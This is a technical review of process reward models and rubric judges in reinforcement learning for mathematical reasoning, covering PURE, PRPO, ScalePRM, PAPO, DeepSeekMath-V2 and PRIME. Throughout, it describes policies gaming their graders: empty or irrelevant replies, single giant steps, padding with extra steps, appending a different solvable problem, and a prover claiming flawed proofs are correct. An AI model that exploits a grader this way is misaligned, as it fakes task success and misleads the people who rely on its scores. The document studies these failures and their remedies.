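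On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs using the sum collapsed at training step 25, with or without the verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average test score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum and step scores alone, training went well until step 270, when the share of right answers dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their runs with step scores alone. Training with the minimum stayed stable when the runs also used verifiable rewards on some problems.

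Runs with step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, in about 30% as many training steps as runs with the verifiable reward. They save less time than that, because the PRM has to score every rollout. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival to PURE, reports 46.8 seconds per training step without a PRM and 80.8 seconds with one. At that ratio, 30% of the steps would take about half the time.

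One result in *Logs of PURE*, an online record of the experiments, weakens the case against the sum. When all 8,000 problems had known answers, the run with the sum was stable and reached an average of 51.2, slightly above the 50.9 reached with the minimum on the same data. The early collapse therefore required both a sum of step scores and a shortage of verified answers.

Gao's runs with raw step scores failed even though every problem had a known answer. This may be because all of Gao's scores were positive, whereas PURE's scorer penalises bad steps. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

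### Where the five points come from

Each model gave one greedy answer per problem on five mathematics tests. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AMC23 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| Verifiable reward alone | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
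| Step scores alone | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 |
| Mixture | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |

The row for step scores contains a misprint, since its five results average 48.3 but the listed average is 49.3. An AMC23 score of 65.0 would produce the listed average. Either way, step scores alone did about as well as the verifiable reward, without using the known answers to the training problems.

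The mixture's lead of 5.0 points over the verifiable reward is much less solid. AMC23 has only 40 problems, of which the model trained with the mixture solved 33 and the one trained with the verifiable reward solved 24. Those nine problems account for 4.5 of the 5.0 points, and the other four tests contribute a net 0.5. The AMC23 score also varied erratically with the number of training problems that had known answers. According to *Logs of PURE*, it was 65.0 with 80 such problems, 82.5 with 800 and 72.5 with all 8,000, while MATH-500 stayed between 81.4 and 82.8. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best of about ten checkpoints from each run, saved every 50 training steps, which made a lucky result more likely.

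The evidence for the mixture is stronger on the other two models. It beat the verifiable reward by 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B, where it gained at least 4 points on each of the three larger tests.

The improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that any particular reward works. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models do not. Comparing rewards on the same model avoids some of this problem, but Cheng and colleagues tested only Qwen models.

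A later experiment suggests that PURE may be less stable with other scorers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran the published PURE code with their own PRMs, using three random seeds per setting. One of these PRMs was trained on the same human labels as Cheng's. With this scorer and the minimum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. They report no test scores for this scorer on that model, either alone or in the mixture, because the policy began hacking too quickly. On the other two models, training with the mixture lasted long enough to test, but at least one seed per model began hacking before the run ended. Their learning rate was twice Cheng's for step scores alone, which may explain some of the difference, but it was the same as Cheng's for the mixture.

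The other PRM learned without labels. A language model was given batches of solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step, and the PRM learned to place the first minus sign where the language model gave it the highest probability. With this PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training on step scores alone with no signs of hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over the three larger tests was 54.3, compared with 52.6 for the verifiable reward. The mixture scored 54.1, so adding known answers brought no gain. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why the unsupervised PRM resisted hacking better. How long training runs before hacking evidently depends on both the PRM and the rule that combines its scores.

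### Planning, one giant step and empty replies

In Cheng's runs with the sum, the policy learned to *think without solving*. The team illustrates the cause with a nine-step rollout about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the sum gave them returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The six steps that solve the problem all got negative returns, including two that the PRM had scored at 0.90 and 0.70. After enough such updates, the policy answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed steps about which identities to use, and never calculated a number.

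PURE uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum, so a wrong solution also lowers the credit for the plan that preceded it. However, if the PRM gives high rewards to planning steps, a plan with no solution after it can still have a high minimum. PURE removes the extra credit for planning within a failed answer, but it doesn't help the PRM detect a missing solution.

Another hack was to write the whole answer as *one giant step*. The software starts a new step at each blank line. In one version of PURE, the baseline was the average score per step in the other answers of the group, and the algorithm subtracted it once for every step. With a baseline of 0.1, an answer with eight steps loses 0.8 and an answer with one step loses 0.1, even if both have the same total reward. The policy learned to avoid blank lines, so the PRM gave the whole answer a single score. In a geometry example, one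 such solution sets up the wrong coordinates and gets $\sqrt{545}$ for a length that is 30.

Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, so that the number of steps no longer matters. Yet Gadetsky and colleagues saw single-step answers again at about training step 100, when they used their unsupervised scorer on Qwen2.5-7B. The baseline was probably not the only cause, because taking the minimum also slightly favours answers with fewer steps.

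With step scores alone, the most common outcome was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not the reply continues. A birthday greeting contains no mathematical error, and if the answer ends there, no later step can lower the minimum score.

Ding and colleagues saw the same decline into short meaningless strings and propose an additional cause. If the early part of an answer scores below average, training makes that part less probable, so the policy reaches the better steps after it less often. Over many updates, its answers get shorter. They call their mathematical argument for this incomplete. Their account explains why long answers become less probable, and it is compatible with the earlier one, which explains why the PRM does not penalise short answers.

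PURE's remedy is the verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems, because a greeting always fails an answer check. Cheng and colleagues also suggest using a PRM that writes out its reasoning before scoring, or retraining the PRM on the policy's new answers, as PRIME does. They tested neither. Engineers can at least detect this hack without known answers. In Gadetsky's run, the mean reply length dropped sharply and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped when Qwen2.5-7B began sending empty replies at about training step 30.

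### A collapse in five updates

A run can still fail when the training data includes known answers. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture again, this time with the process rewards doubled, and logged length, truncation and repetition separately for right and wrong answers. Their repetition score measures how much of an answer's text recurs later in the same answer.

Up to training step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and this did no visible harm. At step 361, a few answers that the verifier marked correct were highly repetitive and ran into the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply. Each training step was a single update, so the collapse took about five updates. Length and repetition kept rising until step 380.

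A truncated answer can pass the check only if the final result comes before the cut-off, so the policy had probably solved these problems and then kept writing. The verifiable reward applies to the whole answer, so it also reinforces the repeated text, which may run to thousands of tokens. The PRM did not penalise this text because its training data, PRM800K, contains nothing like it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these falsely positive examples caused the collapse. The timing fits, but the evidence comes from one run, and the repetition could equally be a sign that earlier updates had already damaged the policy. When they gave highly repetitive answers a reward of zero, training still collapsed. They say this happened because the policy switched to near-synonyms, which the repetition score does not detect. The role of the doubled weight is also unclear, although *When Fine-Grained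 Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that phasing out the process reward reduced hacking in video-editing agents.

### Using the scores that the minimum ignores

When only the lowest step score counts, a wrong answer with one bad step gets the same penalty whether its other steps score 0.3 or 0.9. Ding and colleagues object that this discards useful information, especially about good steps. Their method, Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), keeps every score and uses the final result to shift all of them up or down.

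PRPO first splits each answer into as many as six segments, at points where the policy's next-token entropy is highest. Such peaks often fall on words like "however" or "wait", where the reasoning may change direction. A PRM then gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. The advantage of every token in segment $i$ is

$$A=\frac{r_i-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R-\bar R\big)$$

where $R$ is the answer's outcome reward, $\bar R$ is the group average, and 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong answer has segment scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, right answers get 1 and wrong ones −1, and half the group is right. The outcome term is then −1, and the three segments get advantages of about 0.38, 0.04 and −2.04. A right answer with the same scores would get 2.38, 2.04 and −0.04. Unlike PURE, PRPO directs the penalty at the bad segment and leaves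 the sound ones almost untouched.

The formula does not rule out the reward hacks observed in PURE. An irrelevant reply that the PRM scores at 0.95 gets 1.56 from the first term, and its advantage is 0.56 if half the group's answers are correct. The advantage becomes negative only if more than about 78% of the answers are correct. If every answer in a group is wrong, the outcome term is zero and the PRM alone determines the update.

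On MATH-500, Ding and colleagues report the following accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO + average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO + average step score | 66.0 | 70.6 |

PRPO solved one more problem out of 500 than PURE on the smaller model and three more on the larger, differences that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over settings from 8 to 128 attempts per problem, the larger model solved slightly more problems on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 with PURE, and slightly more on AIME 2025 with PRPO. These results are therefore no evidence that the discarded scores matter much.

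PRPO's lead over GRPO is larger, but the baseline is questionable. Early stopping ended GRPO's run on the smaller model after two epochs, while PRPO trained for eight. GRPO scored 61.2% after training, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured 61.4% for the same model before training and 74.2% after training it with a verifiable reward. Differences in prompts and length limits may explain part of the gap between the two trained scores. PRPO's benefit remains uncertain until someone compares it with a stronger baseline.

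PRPO is also sensitive to its settings. When Ding and colleagues divided answers into equal segments, accuracy on the smaller model fell to 29.8%, and with random cuts it fell to 2.4%. They also tried normalising the step scores by the mean and spread of the current rollouts instead of the fixed values. Accuracy still peaked at 64.0%, but it dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch, a late collapse like the one in Gao's run with normalised step scores.

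*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) makes every step count by using a product of probabilities. It trains a scorer to estimate the probability that each step is sound if all the earlier ones were, and rewards the step with the logarithm of that probability. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the rewards add up to the logarithm of 0.405, which is the estimated probability that the whole answer is right. No reward can be positive, so padding cannot raise the total, and each doubtful step lowers it. The paper reports results on a par with verifiable rewards and less hacking than with other PRMs. It derives the reward from potential-based shaping but does not add it to a verifiable reward, so the 1999 theorem does not protect against answers that the scorer overrates.

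## Language models as judges of each step

DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, without process rewards. For reasoning problems, a program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and a second rule rewarded the required format. With these two rules alone, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning, whether they rate whole answers or single steps, because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

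DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the project and gave up on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the course of research projects, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use learned scorers for helpfulness and safety on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

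### What a written check changes

The PRMs discussed so far compute each score in one pass, with no room to redo a calculation. A *generative* PRM is a language model that writes out its evaluation. For each step, it may repeat the arithmetic or name the rule the step relies on before writing "correct" or "incorrect". After the last step, it judges the whole answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so its verdicts can depend on its checks.

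Such a judge also reads the complete answer before giving its final verdict, so unlike PURE's scorer, it can detect that a reply such as "Happy Birthday" solves nothing. But writing a check for every rollout is slow. The policy also writes most of the text that the judge reads, so it can learn to mislead the judge about what is being graded.

### Step labels from 16 verifications

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a generative PRM without human labels or known answers. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model verify every solution 16 times, step by step. A majority vote decided the label of each step. The training data also needed a coherent written verification of each solution, so they randomly picked one whose labels agreed with the vote at every step.

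The team tested the automatic labels by marking 788 steps in 75 solutions by hand, without seeing those labels. A single verification matched the hand marks on 76% of the steps, and the vote of 16 verifications matched on 89%. If all steps were equally hard and the verifications' errors were independent, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that verifications by the same model often share mistakes, which voting can't remove.

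The judges started from the 14-billion-parameter model. One version learned to give only a verdict on the whole answer, another to label each step and then give a verdict, and a third to write a check before each label. ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 solutions in which a judge must find the first wrong step, and its score balances missed errors against false alarms. The version that labelled steps without written checks scored 67.5, the version with written checks scored 65.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9.

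The judges were slightly worse, scoring 66.4 and 63.2, when the verifier was shown the known answer while labelling. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biases the verifier, so it approves flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers and rejects sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

### Four ways to turn the check into a reward

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It first imitated 113,000 solutions in which tags mark every step and the final answer, and then trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 rollouts each. Let $y$ be 1 if the judge's final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The simplest reward uses the step judgements only indirectly, through their influence on the verdict:

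$$r_{\text{verdict}}=f\cdot y$$

The *step-augmented* reward adds the share of steps that the judge marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$r_{\text{aug}}=f\cdot\Big(0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y\Big)$$

*Selective advantage* starts from $\hat A$, the usual group-normalised advantage of $r_{\text{verdict}}$, and removes it from steps whose label contradicts the verdict. A token in step $j$ gets

$$\hat A^{\text{sel}}=\begin{cases}\hat A & \text{if } \hat A\ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is correct}\\ \hat A & \text{if } \hat A<0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is incorrect}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

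Sound steps in a rejected answer thus lose no probability, unlike under PURE.

The *global step reward*, taken from an earlier method called TANGO, gives each of an answer's $K$ steps a reward $c_k/K$, where $c_k$ is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. It normalises these rewards with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all steps in the group and adds up the current and later ones:

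$$\hat A^{\text{glob}}=0.8\,\hat A+0.2\sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{c_j/K-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in per cent.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random (a coin flip for each answer) | 29.67 |
| Verdict of the judge trained on verdicts only | 33.53 |
| Verdict of the judge with bare step labels | 34.0 |
| Verifiable reward (known answers) | 38 |
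| Verdict of the judge with written checks | 41.13 |
| Global step reward, same judge | 41.19 |
| Selective advantage, same judge | 44.0 |

The step-augmented reward did worst of the four variants. The coin-flip reward left accuracy unchanged, although Qwen2.5-Math models had improved with random rewards in other experiments.

Training on the verdict of the judge with written checks gave an average score of 47.4% across Rahman and colleagues' six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on verifiable rewards. It scored higher on every test, although by only one problem out of 30 on each AIME exam. Averaging over 16 sampled answers per problem reduces the effect of chance and gives six-test averages of 45.2% and 41.4%.

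The two sets of results disagree. In the six-test results, the three tests from the table above average 45.1% for the judge with written checks, 42.4% for verifiable rewards and 42.1% for the judge with bare labels. The judge with written checks leads verifiable rewards by about three points in both sets, but its lead over the judge with bare labels falls from seven points to three in the six-test results. The judge with bare labels was still the better of the two on ProcessBench, so skill at finding the first error in a fixed set of solutions is evidently an unreliable guide to how well a judge works as a reward.

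The judge outperformed known answers even though it can make mistakes. One possible reason is that it is twice the size of the policy and learned from a still larger model, so its verdicts may contain knowledge that an answer key lacks. Another is that it can reject a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning. The experiments do not separate these explanations. They also use only mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, so they do not test the method where it would be most useful, on problems without checkable answers.

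### Appending, inflating and merging

Without the format rule, the policy learned to earn reward by answering the question and then adding a different problem that it could solve. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a morning walk is 204 minutes. The policy answers 2.5, then multiplies a small matrix by −½, and the judge gives the whole text a reward of 1.0. With both judges that label steps, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero. With the judge trained on verdicts alone, this did not happen until about step 400.

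A simple rule stopped this hack. An answer gets zero unless it contains exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A program checks these conditions, so the policy cannot get past them with persuasive wording.

With the step-augmented reward, the policy began splitting its solutions into more steps (*step inflation*), even with the format rule in place. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it used 39, several of which only restated the notation. Both solutions reached the right answer. Splitting raises the reward whenever the judge marks some step as wrong. A rejected answer with one bad step out of four gets 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30, while one with a bad step out of 40 gets 0.39. GRPO can amplify this small difference because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If the judge rejects every answer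 to a problem, training favours answers only by their share of correct steps.

Selective advantage led to even more inflation. As solutions grew longer, the judge found fewer of their errors, and the formula does not penalise a rejected answer if the judge marks none of its steps wrong.

The global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy *merged* its whole solution into one step. The formula shows why. If the judge approves all $K$ steps, the step part of a token's advantage in step $k$, before the weight of 0.2, is

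$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{1/K-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(K-k+1)(1/K-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$. Every token of a correct one-step answer gets (1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 4.5. In an answer with five correct steps, tokens in the first step get 2.5 and those in the last get only 0.5. With ten correct steps, every token gets 0. The rewards $c_k/K$ add up to 1 in all three cases, but dividing by $K$ leaves the later steps with a small share, and the formula subtracts the mean once for every remaining step. Cheng and colleagues traced PURE's single giant step to the same kind of repeated subtraction. If the model merges its steps into one, a single detected error turns the entire reward into −1, but the model still benefits from merging as long as the judge usually approves.

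The policy can also merge steps when the reward is not divided by the step count. Gadetsky and colleagues replaced the human labels in PRM800K with labels from their unsupervised scorer and trained a new PRM on the relabelled data. When the policy trained against this PRM, it no longer sent empty replies but wrote the full solution as one long step.

Rahman and colleagues name a step penalty as the remedy for inflation and merging but do not define it, so other teams cannot reproduce this part of the method. The plain verdict reward avoids both hacks because it does not depend on the number of steps. Selective advantage scored about three points higher, the most that the explicit step labels added in these runs.

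### Agreement among samples as the reward

A vote among verifications can replace known answers in the training data for a judge. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a vote among the policy's own answers could replace the judge. They treated the most common final answer among 16 rollouts as correct and rewarded every rollout that gave it. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with verifiable rewards, but it collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

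The reward reinforces any majority, right or wrong. If nine of 16 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, GRPO gives those nine an advantage of 0.88 and the other seven, including any that were right, −1.13. The wrong majority is larger the next time. Once all 16 agree, every advantage is zero and the rewards can no longer correct the mistake. A related method, Intuitor, rewards the policy's confidence in its own answer. In the same set of experiments, it also collapsed into confident wrong answers after about 150 steps.

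Voting worked for the step labels because a separate model produced the votes before the policy's training began, so the policy could not influence them.

### A rubric inside GRPO

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that grades the reasoning as a whole. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's answer. It wrote an analysis and gave a score of 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for a largely correct one with omissions or minor errors, and 0 for anything worse. *PAPO* adapted this scale from the one used to grade proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

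The motive for using a rubric was that groups of answers with identical rewards give no training signal. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on verifiable rewards, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, mostly because the model answered a growing number of problems correctly in every rollout. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a test of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at training step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. When every answer in a group is correct, a rubric can still rank them by the quality of their reasoning.

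With the rubric score as the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. The answers then grew much longer because the judge gave verbose answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum. Tan and colleagues examined three of the collapsed policy's answers to a problem that asked for all $n$ for which $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. Each time, the policy worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to the same exercise about perpendicular vectors and answered that instead. This closely resembles the appending hack that a different research team found with a different judge in ScalePRM, and it happened even though the judge here had a reference solution.

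The obvious repair is to multiply the rubric score by the verifiable reward, so that a wrong answer gets zero however well it reads. Multiplication prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at only 46.7%, which is no better than verifiable rewards alone. To see why, take a group of eight in which four answers are wrong, three are right with a rubric score of 1, and one is right with a score of 0.5. GRPO normalises all the products together, and the distance between right and wrong answers accounts for most of their spread. The flawed right answer still has a positive advantage:

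| Answer | Product, normalised once | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Right, rubric score 1 | 1.21 | 1.00 + 0.58 = 1.58 |
| Right, rubric score 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.00 − 1.73 = −0.73 |
| Wrong | −0.94 | −1.00 |

*Separate normalisation* is the central idea of PAPO. It computes one advantage from the verifiable reward over the whole group and a second from the rubric scores over the right answers only, then adds the two:

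$$A_i=\frac{r_i^{\text{out}}-\mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}}+\frac{r_i^{\text{proc}}-\mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the verifiable reward, $r^{\text{proc}}$ is the rubric score, and $C$ is the set of correct answers in the group. The second term is zero for wrong answers, so a high rubric score doesn't help them. It is also zero for all answers if fewer than two are correct.

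In a group where every answer is correct, the verifiable reward is always 1, so the product equals the rubric score and the two methods give identical advantages. Any difference between the methods must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers, as in the example. Tan and colleagues nonetheless partly blame the failure of multiplication on all-correct groups, where similar rubric scores leave almost no advantage.

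On Qwen2.5-7B, PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench and was still at that level at the end of training, 8.3 points above the run with verifiable rewards. It improved 28 of 30 results, each averaged over three seeds, across six tests and five models, one of them from outside the Qwen family. This is stronger evidence than in most work on process rewards. The comparison still favours PAPO in one respect, because it had a 20-billion-parameter judge and reference solutions, while the baseline had only final answers.

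A set of controls shows that the content of the scores mattered. Here each method had one matched run:

| Signal used to rank right answers | Best OlympiadBench accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (verifiable reward alone) | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Rubric score | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random score from 0, 0.5 and 1 | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length of the answer | 47.0 | 40.5 |

Random scores also remove the zeros from all-correct groups, but they made the policy worse, so a non-zero gradient is not enough. Scores based on length helped briefly and then did harm. PAPO's answers also grew longer, to about 4,600 tokens, but their accuracy rose too. Some of the extra text was useful. Where both policies answered correctly, 47.7% of PAPO's answers included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on verifiable rewards.

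In groups of eight, the largest size tested in these experiments, the formula always gives a right answer a higher advantage than a wrong one, though sometimes only slightly higher. In larger groups, a right answer can get a lower advantage than a wrong one. If 11 of 16 answers are right and the judge gives one of them 0 and the other ten 1, the low-scoring right answer gets an advantage of −2.49 and each wrong answer gets −1.48. Training would then push harder against the right answer with poor reasoning than against a wrong one.

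### Who checks the judge

Known answers protected PAPO's training from flaws in its judge. A proof has no final answer to compare, so a prover needs a judge reliable enough to train against without that protection. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek built one ten months after the R1 paper. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. It grades the proof as a whole, so nobody has to define a step.

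Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to match their scores. If its output followed the required format, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ the expert's. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score therefore earns the full reward even if the flaws it lists do not exist.

A second judge, the *meta-verifier*, closes the gap. It reads the proof together with the verifier's analysis and checks whether the issues are real and whether they justify the score. It learned this from expert grades of earlier analyses. The verifier's reward became

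$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so a correct score with invented reasons now earns nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality figures itself, however, and the verifier had trained to please it, so part of the rise may be overfitting to its preferences.

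The proof generator then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. Early versions tended to declare their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao's team therefore required a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

In this formula $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the generator's own. If the meta-verifier accepts the self-assessment in full, the rewards are:

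| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns more reward for admitting that its proof fails than for claiming that it is correct, but a stronger proof always earns more, whatever the generator writes about it. A proof that scores 0 earns at most 0.24, while one that scores 0.5 earns at least 0.38.

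As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and the verifier needed new training data, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a problem. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no reported problem, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert opinion. The procedure fails when the verifier misses an error in every analysis, because the flawed proof then enters the training data as correct.

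The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's accuracy. The model used a great deal of computation after training to produce them. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The meta-verifier's contribution to the result is unknown because there was no comparison run without it.

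DeepSeek had cited the resources needed for retraining as a reason to avoid learned scorers in R1. Here, however, the team retrained the verifier on new proofs in every round before resuming training of the generator against it.

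## PRIME: a step scorer retrained alongside the model

A learned scorer is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. If engineers freeze the scorer and train a policy against it, the policy's answers gradually stop resembling that data, and training favours whichever new answers the scorer overrates. DeepSeek dealt with this by retraining its proof verifier between rounds, which required expert labels at first and a lot of sampling later. PRIME, a method from February 2025, retrains a token-level scorer on every batch and needs only the result of the answer check to do so.

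### The law of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm a frozen scorer does. (This is a different Gao from the one who proposed Clip and Delta.) Human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the *true reward*. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies against these scorers. The true reward rose and then fell, while the trained scorer's own score kept climbing.

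Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the curve and are unrelated to the reward weights of the same names. $\alpha$ governs the early gains. Noise in the scorer's judgements lowers it, because some of the training reinforces answers that scored well by chance. $\beta$ governs the decline, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute mainly to answers unlike the scorer's training data. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$ but nearly the same $\alpha$.

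With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, for example, the true reward peaks at 3.1 when $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, or about 10.3. By $d=28$ the policy is no better than at the start.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off in their experiments. At any given divergence, the true reward was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. Retraining looked more promising. If a fresh scorer takes over after each of $k$ equal stretches of the distance $d$, the law predicts an extra true reward of

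$$\beta\, d\log k$$

In the example, using four scorers in turn would raise the true reward at $d=10.3$ from 3.1 to 7.4. These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that every new scorer has the same two constants and that the distances can be added together, and the law cannot hold over very short distances. Even on these assumptions, retraining counters only the decline caused by drift and leaves $\alpha$, and therefore the noise, unchanged.

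Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results do not establish the logarithmic form. More preference data reduced over-optimisation in the 2022 experiments, but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, those experiments yielded no explicit formula for this effect.

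### Token rewards from outcome labels

Retraining an ordinary PRM on every batch would take new step labels each time, from people or from extra sampling. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels by using a method that Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, had developed for choosing among finished answers. The scorer is itself a language model, and its reward for token $y_t$ is

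$$r_\varphi(y_t)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\varphi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\varphi$ is the scorer's probability for the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model's probability for it, and $\lambda$ is a scale, set to 0.05. A token gets 0.035 if the scorer's probability is twice the reference model's, and −0.035 if it is half.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the token rewards add up to one score for the answer $y$:

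$$\sum_t r_\varphi(y_t)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\varphi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training the scorer requires only this total. A logistic function converts it into a number between 0 and 1, and the optimiser adjusts the scorer so that this number predicts whether the answer is correct. Correct answers become more probable under the scorer than under the reference, and incorrect answers less probable.

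A total can be split among tokens in many ways, so this does not yet explain why the individual rewards should mean anything. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards up to token $t$ equals

$$q_t=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r_\varphi(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where $r_\varphi(y)$ is the score of the whole answer and the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model could continue from that point. The exponential is just the ratio $\pi_\varphi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Weighting it by the reference's probability of each continuation cancels the reference's part of the ratio and leaves the scorer's probabilities for the continuations, which sum to 1. Only the ratio for the text already written remains.

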